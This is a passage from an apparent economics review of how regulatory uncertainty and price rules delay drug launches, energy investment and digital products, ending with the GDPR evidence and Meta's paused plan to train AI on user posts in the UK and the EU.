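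To isolate the effect of price, Danzon and colleagues had to estimate what each drug would have earned in countries where it never launched. They used the prices and sales of existing drugs of the same type, measured shortly before the new drug's first launch anywhere. A 10% higher expected price was associated with a 2.7% higher hazard of launch, which is the chance that a drug not yet on sale in a country will go on sale there in the next month. A 10% higher expected sales volume was associated with a 1.0% higher hazard. Companies also launched sooner in their home countries, and those with larger worldwide sales launched sooner in general.

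For most of the drugs, these results mix delays in authorisation with delays over price. But the EU-wide procedure authorised 29 of them in all 14 EU countries in the sample at once. Sweden received 23 of the 29, Italy eight and Portugal five. Danzon and colleagues attribute these differences entirely to pricing and reimbursement. The number of drugs is small, and companies chose which ones to send through the procedure, but the differences show that a single approval for a whole region does not guarantee launches across it.

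Where the common procedure was optional, companies used it less often for drugs with a large expected sales volume in the EU. They may have avoided it because a single authorisation means the same doses and packs everywhere, which makes it easier for traders to buy a drug where it is cheap and resell it where it is expensive. EU law allows this practice, known as parallel trade.

Japan had the highest expected prices in the sample and also the longest average delay, 23.5 months compared with 4.2 in the US. Danzon and colleagues think slow official decisions explain Japan's delays better than companies' reluctance does, whereas low prices seem to have been the main cause in Portugal, a difference that launch dates alone would not have shown.

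In a draft of *Pharmaceutical Price Controls and Entry Strategies*, Kyle (2003) studied whether price controls in one country also affect launches in others, covering 1,604 drugs and 28 countries between 1980 and 2000. After a company launched a drug in a price-controlled country such as France, Italy or Greece, it was less likely to launch it in the remaining countries. An earlier launch in Australia, France, Italy or Japan reduced the chance of launch in the next country by a further 15 to 25% if that country also controlled prices.

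One objection is that drugs launched early in Italy may have had weaker prospects abroad. A finding in the published version, Kyle (2007), partly answers this objection. After parallel trade became legal, companies delayed launches in low-price European countries for longer. Legalisation made a low price in one country more costly for the company but did not change the drugs. However, Kyle warned in the draft that the effect attributed to price controls might come from other policies that slow launches, such as support for domestic industry.

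Cockburn and colleagues tried to deal with this problem. In their basic estimates, extensive price controls lengthened the wait for a drug by about 25%, after adjusting for population, income and patent law. They then used instrumental variables, which are factors that influence a government's choice of policy but should affect drug launches only through that policy. These included how hard it is to change policy in a country's political system and whether its government leans left or right. With these variables, the estimated effect rose to more than 80%, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

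Patents sped up launches. Launching a drug in a new country can require local trials, a distribution network and visits to doctors, and a company has little reason to pay for these if a rival can immediately sell a copy. Cockburn and colleagues used their basic estimates to simulate a country with neither drug patents nor price controls, where a quarter of drugs would arrive within 4.63 years. Long patents on the drug itself reduced this to 3.18 years, and adding price controls to those patents raised it to 4.09.

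Some late launches may do patients little harm. Cockburn and colleagues found that drugs took longer to reach countries with more capable bureaucracies. A typical increase in bureaucratic quality lengthened the wait by almost 50% for drugs without US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval, which were probably weaker on average, but by only 3% for FDA-approved drugs.

The same study indirectly tests the option to wait. If companies delayed launches to learn how profitable a country would be, the hazard of launch should rise over time as they learn more. Cockburn and colleagues found that it fell, and concluded that this kind of learning was probably unimportant for drugs. The test is weak because companies launch first where a drug will sell well. The launches still missing after five years are mostly poor prospects, so the hazard could fall even if companies were learning throughout.

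### How a low price in one country can delay launches in another

Many governments decide what to pay for a drug partly based on what other countries pay, a practice called external reference pricing. In a simplified example, a large country buys a million packs of a drug each year and pays the average price in four other countries. Three of them pay €100 a pack. The fourth is a small country that would buy 50,000 packs and offers €60. The drug costs nothing to make, and the three countries paying €100 ignore foreign prices.

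| | Skip the small country | Launch there at €60 |
|---|---|---|
| Average price in the reference countries | €100 | €90 |
| Annual revenue in the large country | €100 million | €90 million |
| Annual revenue in the small country | 0 | €3 million |
| Total from both | €100 million | €93 million |

The company earns €7 million more each year by staying out. If the small country offers a price p, launching pays only when the revenue gained there exceeds the revenue lost in the large country:

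50,000p > 1,000,000 × (100 − p)/4

This holds only if p is above €83.33, so the small country could offer €80 for a drug that costs nothing to make and still not get it.

Nothing in this example is uncertain, so clearer rules would not bring the launch forward. The company may still launch in the small country shortly before its patent expires, when it has little revenue left to protect in the large one. Anyone looking only at the dates might easily blame bureaucracy for the delay of many years.

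Actual rules vary between countries. *Reference Pricing as a Deterrent to Entry* (Maini and Pammolli, 2023) reports that France compares its prices with those in Germany, Italy, Spain and the UK, while Estonia compares its prices with those in Hungary, Latvia and Lithuania. Most countries use an average, but a few, including Poland and Romania, use the lowest price. If the large country in the example used the lowest price, the company would lose €40 million a year there to earn €3 million in the small one. Some governments treat foreign prices only as a guide, which weakens the effect.

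Maini and Pammolli measured the delays this causes in Europe, using sales data from 2002 to 2012. Their main sample has 481 drugs, and they estimated their model of launch decisions on 87 whose patent protection had ended by 2012. They could not see when companies applied for a price, so a drug held up in a ministry looked the same as one that a company was deliberately withholding. In their model, a delay is more likely to be deliberate in a small, low-price country that larger, richer countries use as a reference, and more likely to be accidental where the drug would have sold well.

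An older survey of manufacturers gives this approach some support. In Western Europe, countries that took longer to process pricing applications also received drugs later. Maini and Pammolli found no such correlation in the poorer countries of Eastern Europe, so slow processing does not explain which of those countries waited longest.

By one estimate, linking prices across borders (reference pricing) delays launches by up to a year per drug in eight lower-income European countries. Companies earn an average of €18 million more per drug by delaying these launches. That is a small amount for a successful medicine, but equals about 40% of what the average drug earns in Eastern Europe over its lifetime. The estimate includes the effect of parallel trade, which cannot be separated from reference pricing in the data, and it depends on the model's assumptions about which delays are deliberate.

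Maini and Pammolli suggest that the EU could pay companies a lump sum of about €18 million per drug to launch promptly everywhere. In the example above, €7 million a year would be enough, less than the €10 million the large country would save through its lower price. They also warn that publishing the prices countries really pay, which many health campaigners want, could make the delays worse, because governments could then copy low prices more accurately.

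### Most-favoured-nation pricing in the United States

If the US bases its drug prices on European ones, it takes the place of the large country in the example, and its market is far larger. Kyle put annual drug revenue in 2000 at $97 billion in the US and $51 billion in the five biggest European markets combined, so losing 1% of US revenue would cost the industry as much as losing 1.9% of its combined revenue in those five markets. A company might then reject a price in Belgium or Portugal that it would once have accepted, because accepting it could reduce US revenue too much.

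US politicians proposed versions of reference pricing in 2018 and 2019. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "most-favoured-nation" pricing, under which Americans should pay no more for a drug than people in comparable wealthy countries. His administration then sought agreements with individual manufacturers, starting with Pfizer in September 2025. The agreements covered the US prices of new drugs and some existing ones, so a company planning a European launch had to consider how its price there might limit what it could charge in America.

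Some companies responded by asking Europeans to pay more. Eli Lilly sharply raised the UK list price of its weight-loss drug Mounjaro in September 2025, and Bristol Myers Squibb said it would launch its schizophrenia drug Cobenfy there at the US list price. Raising the price in the smaller market protects revenue in the larger one, as staying out does, provided buyers in the smaller market agree to pay.

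It is harder to tell whether the policy has also delayed European launches. If a drug is missing from France in 2026, the company may be withholding it or still negotiating its price. Even in the 1990s, drugs in Danzon and colleagues' sample took an average of 15 months to reach France, so the effect of a 2025 policy would take several years to show clearly in the number of launches.

If delays appear, some may result from real uncertainty. An executive order is easier to reverse than a statute, and a company may not know which drugs or countries a future US rule will cover. Since the company cannot easily take back a low European price, it has a reason to wait even if it would accept that price under today's US rules.

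### Unclear approval standards for medical devices

Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) examines what happens when companies do not know what a regulator will ask for, a question on which price studies reveal little. Stern studies high-risk medical devices, which the FDA must approve before companies can sell them in the US. When a company submits the first device of a new type, the company and the agency may both be unsure what evidence should be enough. Later applicants can see what the agency accepted.

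Earlier research had found that the first drugs of a kind had an advantage in getting approval, but Stern found that the first medical device of a type spent several months longer in review than those that followed. Technical novelty accounted for little of the difference, although unfamiliar technology might be expected to need more scrutiny. Approval times fell after the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device. Even strict guidelines can have this effect, since a company that knows which tests to run can run them before it applies.

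Stern also found that small companies were less likely to be first with a new type of device. This is consistent with long reviews doing the most harm to companies with little money, but small companies may also follow others for reasons unrelated to the FDA, such as a lack of research staff.

The evidence that going first is costly is therefore fairly good. It is less clear whether companies hold back because of that cost, since review times cover only the devices that companies submitted. They don't show whether a company shelved a device because the standard was unclear, or waited two years for a rival to go first. The FDA's guidelines may have encouraged such companies to apply as well as shortening reviews, in which case review times understate the benefit of clear rules.

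### What carries over to AI

Reference pricing has a rough counterpart in AI, because terms that a developer accepts in one country can become a precedent elsewhere. If a developer builds a way for users in one small country to keep their conversations out of training data, it can no longer tell other regulators that this is impossible. The concession might harm the developer little in the small country but a great deal if larger countries demanded it too. The developer could then do better by staying out of the small country, even if the law there were clear.

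This effect is probably less reliable in AI than in medicines. Under reference pricing, a low price in one country can lower the price in another almost automatically, whereas a regulator has to decide to copy another regulator's terms and needs the legal power to impose them. Also, once a large market has imposed a condition, a developer has much less to lose by accepting it in a small one. Small countries that want new models early might therefore benefit from copying a larger neighbour's terms and being cautious about introducing new conditions first.

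Frontier AI developers may also share drug companies' tendency to launch at home first. Danzon and colleagues found this tendency even after allowing for price, market size and differences between countries. Most leading developers of frontier models outside China are American, so some of the US lead in release dates would probably exist even if European law were the same as US law.

Medicines need approval before sale, but neither the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models nor California's SB 53 requires a developer to obtain a licence before release, so a late launch of such a model cannot be explained by a wait for approval. Stern measured the disadvantage of going first as a longer review, but for AI it would more likely be an investigation after launch. Governments also do not negotiate national prices for chatbot subscriptions, so estimates of how price controls affect drug launches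 cannot be applied to AI.

Another important difference is that medicines have long patents. A drug company can keep a medicine out of Romania for a year and then sell it there for years without competition from identical copies. Frontier models age quickly and have close rivals, so withholding a launch to avoid a precedent costs an AI developer more, and it should happen less often for a given amount of risk. A developer that does withhold one model has the same reason to withhold the next, because the precedent would be just as costly. A sign of this would be a feature that stays missing from a region through several generations of models, while the models themselves arrive more or less on time.

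## Waiting for courts and legislatures: evidence from energy

Energy companies' investments are a better test of real options theory than drug launches. A wind farm or a pollution filter can cost more than $100 million and has little value anywhere else, and public records show when it began operating. US companies in different states may also face different legal prospects at the same time, so economists can compare companies that doubted a rule would apply to them with companies that were fairly sure it would.

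### Oil drilling and expected prices

The cleanest measurement concerns uncertainty about prices. An oil company cannot recover the cost of drilling a well, but it can usually wait a year to drill. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (Kellogg 2014) compared drilling in Texas with how much traders expected the oil price to fluctuate. The price of options on oil futures reflects this, because traders pay more for an option when they expect large price swings. The futures price shows roughly what oil price they expect. Expected volatility and expected price can move separately, so Kellogg could distinguish the effect of a more uncertain price from that of a lower one.

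Companies responded to changes in expected volatility about as strongly as the theory says they should, and ignoring these changes would have cost them a significant amount. Option prices explained drilling better than measures based on past price movements, which suggests companies were looking ahead. Probably few drilling managers calculate an investment threshold, but they seem to behave as if they did.

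Most legal rules have no equivalent of an options market, so studies of regulation have to measure uncertainty in other ways.

### A lawsuit over pollution control

The closest match to safety investment in AI is pollution control at coal-fired power plants, because that spending reduced harm to other people. In *Waiting on the Courts*, Dorsey (2017) studied the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced in 2005 to reduce sulphur dioxide in 28 eastern states. Plants already had to surrender one permit for each ton they emitted, and from 2010 the rule would require two. Permits saved from earlier years would still cover one ton each, so plants had a reason to cut emissions before the rule began.

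Florida, Minnesota and Texas, on the edge of the area, asked a court to exclude them, arguing that their pollution did little harm in other states. Until the court's final ruling in December 2008, plants in these three states had a better chance of escaping the rule than plants elsewhere in the area. Dorsey used this difference to measure uncertainty. The rule's text was the same for both groups, so its strictness on paper could not explain any difference in their behaviour.

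Plants had two main ways to reduce emissions. They could install a scrubber, which removes sulphur from the exhaust. At the $319 per kilowatt that Dorsey assumed, a scrubber for a 500-megawatt plant would cost about $160 million, which the plant could not recover. Or they could switch to coal with less sulphur, which raises operating costs but requires little upfront spending. Plants usually buy coal on one-year contracts, so they can soon switch back.

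Among boilers that had no scrubber in 2004, those in the three states were 12 percentage points less likely to have one by 2009 than those in the other covered states. There is weaker evidence that their owners bought cleaner coal instead. The court kept Texas and Florida under the rule, and in 2010 boilers there became more likely to get scrubbers than boilers in the other covered states. This timing is consistent with a response to the court's decision, because a scrubber takes one to two years to install. The court excluded Minnesota, and none of the nine boilers there without scrubbers got one in 2010 or 2011.

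The three states' boilers were already newer and cleaner, so their owners had less pollution to cut. About 40% had scrubbers in 2004, compared with 15% in the other covered states. Dorsey therefore matched the 81 boilers in the three states with similar ones elsewhere under the rule. A gap of about 0.1 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of fuel remained, compared with an average of 0.7 pounds before the rule. The gap also appeared among companies that owned plants in both groups of states, so differences in managers' attitudes are unlikely to explain it. The published version, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), reports that plants less likely to face the rule reduced pollution by 13% less on average.

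The estimated cost is much less stable. Dorsey put it at $386 million in January 2017 and $252 million in April, and the published figure is $124 million. The April estimate was $333 million in extra permit costs in Texas and Florida, minus $81 million that Minnesota plants saved by not building scrubbers they turned out not to need. If the court had excluded all three states, the same delays would have saved money.

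The effect also depended on who carried the financial risk. Some utilities can charge their customers for approved investments, plus a return. The lawsuit raised emission rates by about 0.24 pounds at plants without this protection, all of them in Texas, but by only about 0.08 pounds at plants with it. AI developers have no such protection, so they are more like the Texas plants.

### Uncertainty and low odds

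Dorsey kept the text of the rule constant, but the lawsuit both made plants in the three states less sure of the outcome and lowered the average permit cost they could expect. Dorsey acknowledges that policy uncertainty usually means a change in the probability that a fixed rule will apply, and rarely more variation around the same average.

In an invented example that ignores discounting, a scrubber costs 10 and saves its owner 16 if the court upholds the rule and 6 if it does not. Both totals include 1 saved before the ruling, which an owner who waits for the ruling loses.

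| Chance that the court upholds the rule | Expected gain from installing now | Expected gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.5 |
| 30% | −1 | 1.5 |

At 50%, installing a scrubber immediately would be profitable on average, and the owner waits only to learn from the ruling. At 30%, it would lose money on average, so even an owner who ignored the value of waiting would not install one. Neither owner has a scrubber before the ruling, and both install one if the court upholds the rule. Dorsey's results therefore cannot show how much of the delay came from uncertainty and how much from lower odds.

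Settling the law early can reduce investment. If each owner has a 90% chance of needing a scrubber, all of them install one immediately, but if the court ruled first, the one in ten who didn't need a scrubber would never build one.

Early clarity can even increase pollution. Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang (2022), in *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity*, studied a later federal rule on mercury and other toxic emissions from coal plants. They modeled how generators decide whether to install controls or close, and used the model to infer how likely the generators thought enforcement was. That probability fell to 43%. Settling the matter early would have raised profits by $1.39 billion, but also pollution costs by $0.65 billion to $1.78 billion. If closures had been unlikely, early clarity would have reduced pollution instead. This suggests that uncertainty led some owners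 to close plants they would otherwise have kept running.

### States with a history of reversals

Companies may also judge whether a law will last by whether its makers repealed earlier ones. Many US states have renewable portfolio standards, which require utilities to obtain a set share of their electricity from renewable sources. A wind farm built to meet such a standard loses much of its value if the state repeals the standard. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, measured this risk using states' records on a different reform. Twenty-four states passed laws to restructure their electricity industries between 1996 and 2001, and eight of them repealed those laws between 2001 and 2007. Investors could reasonably suspect that these eight were more likely to reverse policy again.

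An early presentation of the study, Fabrizio's *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2011), covers annual investment from 1990 to 2010. New renewable capacity rose from an average of 28 megawatts a year before the standard to 204 afterwards in states with no repeal, and from 45 to 108 in states with a repeal. Fabrizio told The Daily Free Press, a student newspaper, that after adjusting for other differences she found no significant effect of the standards in states with a repeal.

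To separate uncertainty from strictness, Fabrizio compared renewable standards in states with and without a repeal, and found no difference. She also calculated each state's shortfall, which is how much more renewable electricity its standard required than existing plants could supply. A history of repeal weakened investors' response to a shortfall in the state itself, but not to one in the wider region. If these states had simply been bad places to build, both responses should have been weak. But only eight states had a repeal, and the risk of repeal lowers the average value of a standard as well as making it uncertain.

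### A tax credit that kept expiring

Since 1992 the US government has given wind farms a tax credit for each unit of electricity they produce in their first ten years. Congress repeatedly let the credit expire and later renewed it, and investment collapsed in the gaps. Barradale (2010), in *Impact of public policy uncertainty on renewable energy investment*, blamed uncertainty about whether the credit would return, and disputed the common conclusion that wind power could not survive without the subsidy. In Barradale's account, the uncertainty disrupted negotiations between wind developers and the companies that buy their electricity, which usually have to agree on a price for many years. A developer can accept a lower price if the credit returns, so both sides have a reason to postpone signing until Congress decides.

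Barradale's evidence came from interviews and a 2006 survey of 847 energy professionals, reported in the dissertation *Practitioner Perspectives Matter* (2010). Because the survey asked people in the industry how they made decisions, it could separate the effect of not having the credit from the effect of doubt about whether it would return. Only 9.7% of those invited responded, and Barradale warned that they did not represent the whole industry. Their answers are better evidence of why deals stalled than of how much investment was lost as a result.

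*The Dynamic Efficiency of Policy Uncertainty* (Chen 2024) supports part of Barradale's argument, estimating that only about 22% of wind farms would have been unprofitable without the credit. But Chen also found that uncertainty sped up investment before the credit expired. A wind farm that began operating by the deadline secured the credit for ten years. Hassett and Metcalf described this situation, in which companies hurry to invest because doing so secures the current terms.

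Chen inferred investors' beliefs by comparing these rushed years with a later period for which the government had announced the credit several years ahead. In 2011, investors behaved as if the credit had about a 30% chance of renewal. If they had been certain of renewal, they would have started 53% fewer projects that year and about 24% more in an average year from 2012 to 2018. The total number of projects would have been roughly the same, but more would have used better turbines, and total output would have been 8.7% higher.

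Chen's study also comes closest to separating the effect of uncertainty from the effect of the level of support. In one simulation, the average chance of renewal stayed the same, but investors learned the outcome before deciding whether to build. This recovered 14% of the benefit to society of removing uncertainty completely. The other 86% came from raising investors' average expected subsidy. These shares depend on Chen's model and describe one industry, but they suggest that much of the harm people attribute to uncertainty comes from investors expecting less support.

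The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 promised wind and solar companies long-term tax credits, but Congress cut them short in July 2025. To qualify, new projects had to begin construction by 4 July 2026 or be operating by the end of 2027. The earlier deadlines suggest this one would cause a rush followed by a slump. In 2026 the EPA also overturned its 2009 "endangerment finding", the legal basis for its rules on greenhouse gases, according to Equitable Growth's *The unintended macroeconomic effects of U.S. climate policy uncertainty* (2026).

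Research on the wider economy also links uncertainty to lower investment. In *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, Gavriilidis, Kanzig and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty about US climate policy from newspaper coverage. To separate its effects from those of economic conditions, they used changes in uncertainty that appeared to have other causes. They found that higher uncertainty reduced output and raised prices, and that companies more exposed to climate change cut investment and research more. Emissions fell, whereas the plants in Dorsey's study polluted more. These findings are compatible because an economy that produces less may also pollute less, even if companies postpone buying cleaner equipment. The estimates cover climate policy uncertainty in general, so they do not measure how much the reversals of 2025 and 2026 reduced investment.

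### Companies that invest despite uncertainty

Some power companies have invested heavily without waiting for clear rules. Volker Hoffmann, Thomas Trautmann and Jens Hamprecht, in *Regulatory Uncertainty* (2009), studied German electricity generators under the EU's emissions trading system. The companies did not necessarily postpone investment, even though they did not know how many emission permits they would receive in later years and the number could greatly affect a new plant's profits.

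Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht gave three reasons why companies invested instead of waiting. Companies wanted to secure resources that competitors might otherwise take, such as a good site for a power plant. They could also make better use of resources they already had, such as technical knowledge. Finally, investing relieved pressure from politicians and the public, who might have treated a delay as a refusal to modernise.

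These reasons are compatible with real options theory, since each makes delay more costly or investment more valuable. They also show that an unclear rule is not enough to predict that a company will wait. But the study had no comparison group of similar companies with clear rules, so it cannot show whether its companies would have invested earlier or more without the uncertainty. Case studies like this can show that uncertainty does not always stop investment, while Dorsey and Fabrizio estimate its average effect.

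Companies may also invest because they expect a future law to spare them. In Barradale's research, energy professionals multiplied the likely carbon price by the chance that a particular plant would have to pay it. Barradale argued that this helps explain why plans for coal plants surged in 2005 and 2006, when many people expected climate legislation, and later declined. Similarly, an AI developer might launch under an unclear law because it expects regulators to exempt existing services or to pursue a larger rival first.

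### Why a power plant can wait longer than an AI model

The firmest finding is that companies postpone expensive, irreversible investments in equipment when the equipment's value depends on a rule that may be repealed or may not apply to them. Dorsey and Fabrizio each found this, using different rules and different measures of risk. It is less certain how much of the delay comes from uncertainty itself rather than from changes in the average cost or benefit companies expect from the rule. Only Kellogg cleanly separates the two effects, and that study concerns oil prices.

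The finding does not apply well to the launch of a single AI model because power plants last much longer than models do. Plants in the three states waited about 43 months for the court's final ruling, roughly 12% of a 30-year plant's life, and most of the savings from a scrubber would still lie ahead. A frontier model would be obsolete long before such a ruling. The energy studies are a better guide to spending on data centres, security systems and other assets that serve several generations of models.

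Unlike a coal plant, which cannot move to a state with clearer law, a developer can also leave one region and offer the same model in others. The developer's response to an unclear rule may therefore resemble the plant closures in Gowrisankaran and colleagues' study more than a delay in installing a scrubber.

The plants in Dorsey's study also kept selling electricity at full capacity while they postponed pollution control, so they lost no sales by waiting, whereas a developer that withholds a launch does. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether unclear law delays launches. It is more relevant to products already on sale, whose developers may prefer safeguards that are easy to reverse, such as limits on use, to expensive ones that are hard to undo.

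## One data protection law, two regulators: evidence from the GDPR

The GDPR offers evidence about digital products, which a company can sell in one region and withhold from another. The EU adopted the law in April 2016, and it took effect on 25 May 2018. Economists have measured what happened to start-ups and phone apps around those dates, but the law brought costs and uncertainty at the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. A later dispute over whether Meta could train AI on its users' posts comes closer to separating them. The UK and the EU had broadly the same law, but their regulators took very different amounts of time to settle the question.

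### Investment in start-ups

Investors made fewer deals with young European technology companies after the GDPR took effect, according to Jia, Jin and Wagman's *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021). The study uses a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in Europe over the same period. One comparison group was the US. The other was mainly Australia, Canada, China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia and South Korea, as the three economists explained in Competition Policy International. The method assumes that without the GDPR, investment in Europe would have changed by the same amount as in the comparison group.

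The data cover January 2014 to April 2019. INFORMS (2021), the association that publishes the journal, reported that the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the US, with a similar result for the other countries. The fall was about 31% for companies that depend heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals. These figures may overstate Europe's loss, since a deal that moved from the EU to the US because of the GDPR would count twice, once as a European loss and once as an American gain.

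The timing is only weak evidence about the cause. The effects were much smaller between 2016 and 2018, when companies knew the law was coming but nobody had seen an authority enforce it. They were largest in the first six months after May 2018, and some lasted another six. This pattern would appear if investors were waiting for the first enforcement cases, but also if they had decided that companies with compliance costs were worth less. Jia mentioned both explanations to INFORMS and noted that authorities in different member states might accept different forms of compliance.

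Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, used a stricter comparison. They compared industries that depend heavily on personal data with industries that do not, in both Europe and the US, so that a general slump in European investment would not look like an effect of the law. In the data-heavy European industries, financing rounds that included US investors but no EU ones fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups. Lead investors also tended to be closer to the companies they financed. Foreign investors may have found the law harder to judge from a distance. That would suggest that uncertainty mattered, since a start-up's compliance costs are the same whoever finances it. But those costs could also explain the fall, because US investors could invest in American companies that did not have them.

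### The missing apps

The largest estimates of the GDPR's effects come from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%. Nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed, so some of the apps that developers never released would have become popular. Janßen and colleagues therefore estimated that the fall in new apps would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%.

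The GDPR covers any app that processes data about people in the EU, wherever its developer is. Hardly any apps fell outside it, so the study has no comparison group like the American start-ups. Janßen and colleagues instead mostly compared the same store before and after May 2018, and used Apple's store as a check.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google was itself removing apps from the Play Store at the time. It had announced a minimum technical standard for apps in December 2017, and it was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps in one day, more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the number in its store hardly changed that spring. The estimate that a third of apps left because of the law is therefore probably much too high.

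The fall in new apps is better supported. Both stores gained roughly 200,000 apps a quarter until the middle of 2017 and about half as many by late 2018, and Google's clean-up cannot explain the decline in Apple's store. But the decline began well before May 2018 in both stores. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or the market for apps may have been maturing.

Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. Asked what made compliance difficult, 85% named administrative burdens, 48% additional costs and 36% a lack of knowledge about the law's details. One in seven had removed an app, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. One developer reported withdrawing several small apps to reduce risk because the legal situation was uncertain. More developers named costs than a lack of knowledge, but the survey reached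 only developers who were still in business. A lack of knowledge also does not necessarily mean that the law was unclear, since a small developer may never have read a clear rule.

### Why a count of missing products cannot separate cost from doubt

A clear rule that is expensive to comply with can keep an app off the market permanently, while an unclear rule may delay it only until the developer learns what the rule requires. A count of new apps does not distinguish between these cases, because the app is missing from the count in both.

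The two cases would look different only after the law is clarified, when some of the postponed apps should appear. The app data end five quarters after the GDPR took effect and the investment data end after 11 months, but courts and regulators have taken many years to work out what the law means. Janßen and colleagues' model includes uncertainty about which apps will succeed but not about the law, so it attributes the whole effect to higher costs and lower revenue.

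Dorsey could study uncertainty among coal plant owners because a lawsuit made some of them less sure than others that the same rule would apply to them. The GDPR took effect for everyone on the same day, so the studies of 2018 lack such a contrast in certainty, but Meta's case has one.

### Meta's training plan

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission that it planned to train AI models on public posts and comments by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The Commission is Meta's lead regulator under the GDPR because Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin. *AI at Risk in the EU* (Arnal, 2025) reports that the plan covered posts going back to 2007. Meta relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis, so it would not ask users for consent, though they could object. On 6 June noyb, a privacy group led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained to 11 national authorities.

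Meta paused the plan in both the EU and the UK on 14 June. The Irish regulator had asked for a delay on behalf of the other European authorities, according to an update to *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* by Fratta (2024), a Meta privacy director. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had also requested one, according to its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024). Fratta added that Meta could not launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe for the time being, because without local data it would be "a second-rate experience".

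The British pause lasted three months. In September, Meta announced in *Building AI Technology for the UK in a Responsible and Transparent Way* (2024) that training would go ahead, and credited the "clarity and certainty" from its talks with the regulator. Meta had made it simpler for users to object and given them longer to do so. On 13 September the ICO (2024) said it would monitor the training but had not approved it, and that Meta remained responsible for showing that it complied with the law.

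In the EU, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, the body in which national authorities coordinate, for a formal opinion that same month. Before the Board responded, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on 4 October that a legitimate interest can be purely commercial. The Board issued its opinion on 17 December. As Arnal summarises it, a company that relies on legitimate interests must identify a lawful interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and show that people's own interests and rights do not outweigh it. That last test depends partly on what people could reasonably expect, given factors such as whether their posts were public and what the company had told them. The Board also warned that unlawful training could make later use of a model unlawful, unless the model was truly anonymous. It left the assessment of each model to national authorities.

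Meta revised its plan and announced on 14 April 2025 that it would start training, as Fortune's *Meta is once again playing with fire in Europe* (2025) reported. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), published on 21 May, Meta made several changes after recommendations from the regulator and comments from other authorities. It gave users more notice, made the objection form easier to use and available inside the apps, and told people how to make all their published posts private. It also updated its measures for removing identifying details and for filtering the training data and the model's outputs, and revised its risk assessments. The regulator required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked.

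Two days after that statement, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer association's request to stop the training. It provisionally found that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. Training began on 27 May. In August a court in Schleswig rejected a similar request from a Dutch foundation because the matter was no longer urgent. Both were interim proceedings, so neither court made a final ruling on whether the training was lawful.

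| | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Meta pauses its plan | 14 June 2024 | 14 June 2024 |
| Guidance from regulators | Private talks, summer 2024 | Board's opinion, 17 December 2024 |
| Meta announces that it will go ahead | 13 September 2024 | 14 April 2025 |
| Days from pause to announcement | 91 | 304 |
| Lead regulator's public position | No approval, continued monitoring | No approval, continued monitoring, report required |

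### Arnal's argument

Arnal, of the Brussels think tank CEPS, concludes that the way the EU implements the GDPR, rather than the regulation itself, holds back new technology. The UK kept a very similar law but has one regulator to interpret it. Arnal counts 46 authorities that could each interpret the GDPR differently: 27 national authorities in the EU, another 16 in Germany's states, and one each in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The European Data Protection Board is supposed to reconcile their views, but its opinion on AI models set out general criteria that each authority must still apply.

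The Irish regulator had good reason to consult the others first, because they had often disputed its earlier decisions and the Board had then imposed its own view. A quick Irish decision in Meta's favour might not have lasted, so it would have given the company little certainty. Arnal therefore wants the Board to have more resources and the power to issue specific, binding answers. Arnal also cites the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which the Italian authority blocked in early 2025 while the French and Spanish authorities opened investigations. Arnal expects such disagreements to harm start-ups most, since they cannot afford the lawyers that Meta can.

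The comparison between the UK and the EU supports part of this argument. Meta paused the same plan in both places on the same day, but took 213 days longer to restart it in the EU. Unfinished preparation is unlikely to explain the gap, because Meta had already notified European users. The general wording of the GDPR cannot explain it either, since the UK's version was much the same.

Market size would, if anything, have produced the opposite result. The EU has more than six times the UK's population, so each month of delay probably cost Meta more there. Under the theory of waiting, a company facing equally vague laws and similar maximum fines should wait longer in the smaller market.

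Arnal is less convincing on what the British regulator did. He writes that the UK quickly determined that Meta could train its model, but also reports that the ICO gave no approval. In reply to a complaint from a digital rights group, the ICO's *Response to Open Rights Group 25 September 2024* (2024) repeated that it had not approved the plan and said only that it was confident in its approach. In October 2024 the ICO refused a request to publish its correspondence with Meta, arguing that publication would make companies less willing to talk to it.

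Meta's talks with the UK regulator reduced its doubt about enforcement by showing that the regulator was unlikely to stop it, but they did not settle what the law meant. Because the talks were private, a start-up with a similar plan learned much less. The European Data Protection Board's opinion took longer and was less specific about Meta, but any company could read it.

The Irish regulator did not formally approve the plan either. *Meta Is About to Start AI Training on Public EU User Data*, a commentary from the US think tank ICLE, interpreted the regulator's statement as implying that it had no objection, but noted that other authorities and the courts might disagree. In both places, Meta resumed once its main regulator stopped asking it to wait, although the legal question remained partly open.

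### Stricter enforcement or company strategy

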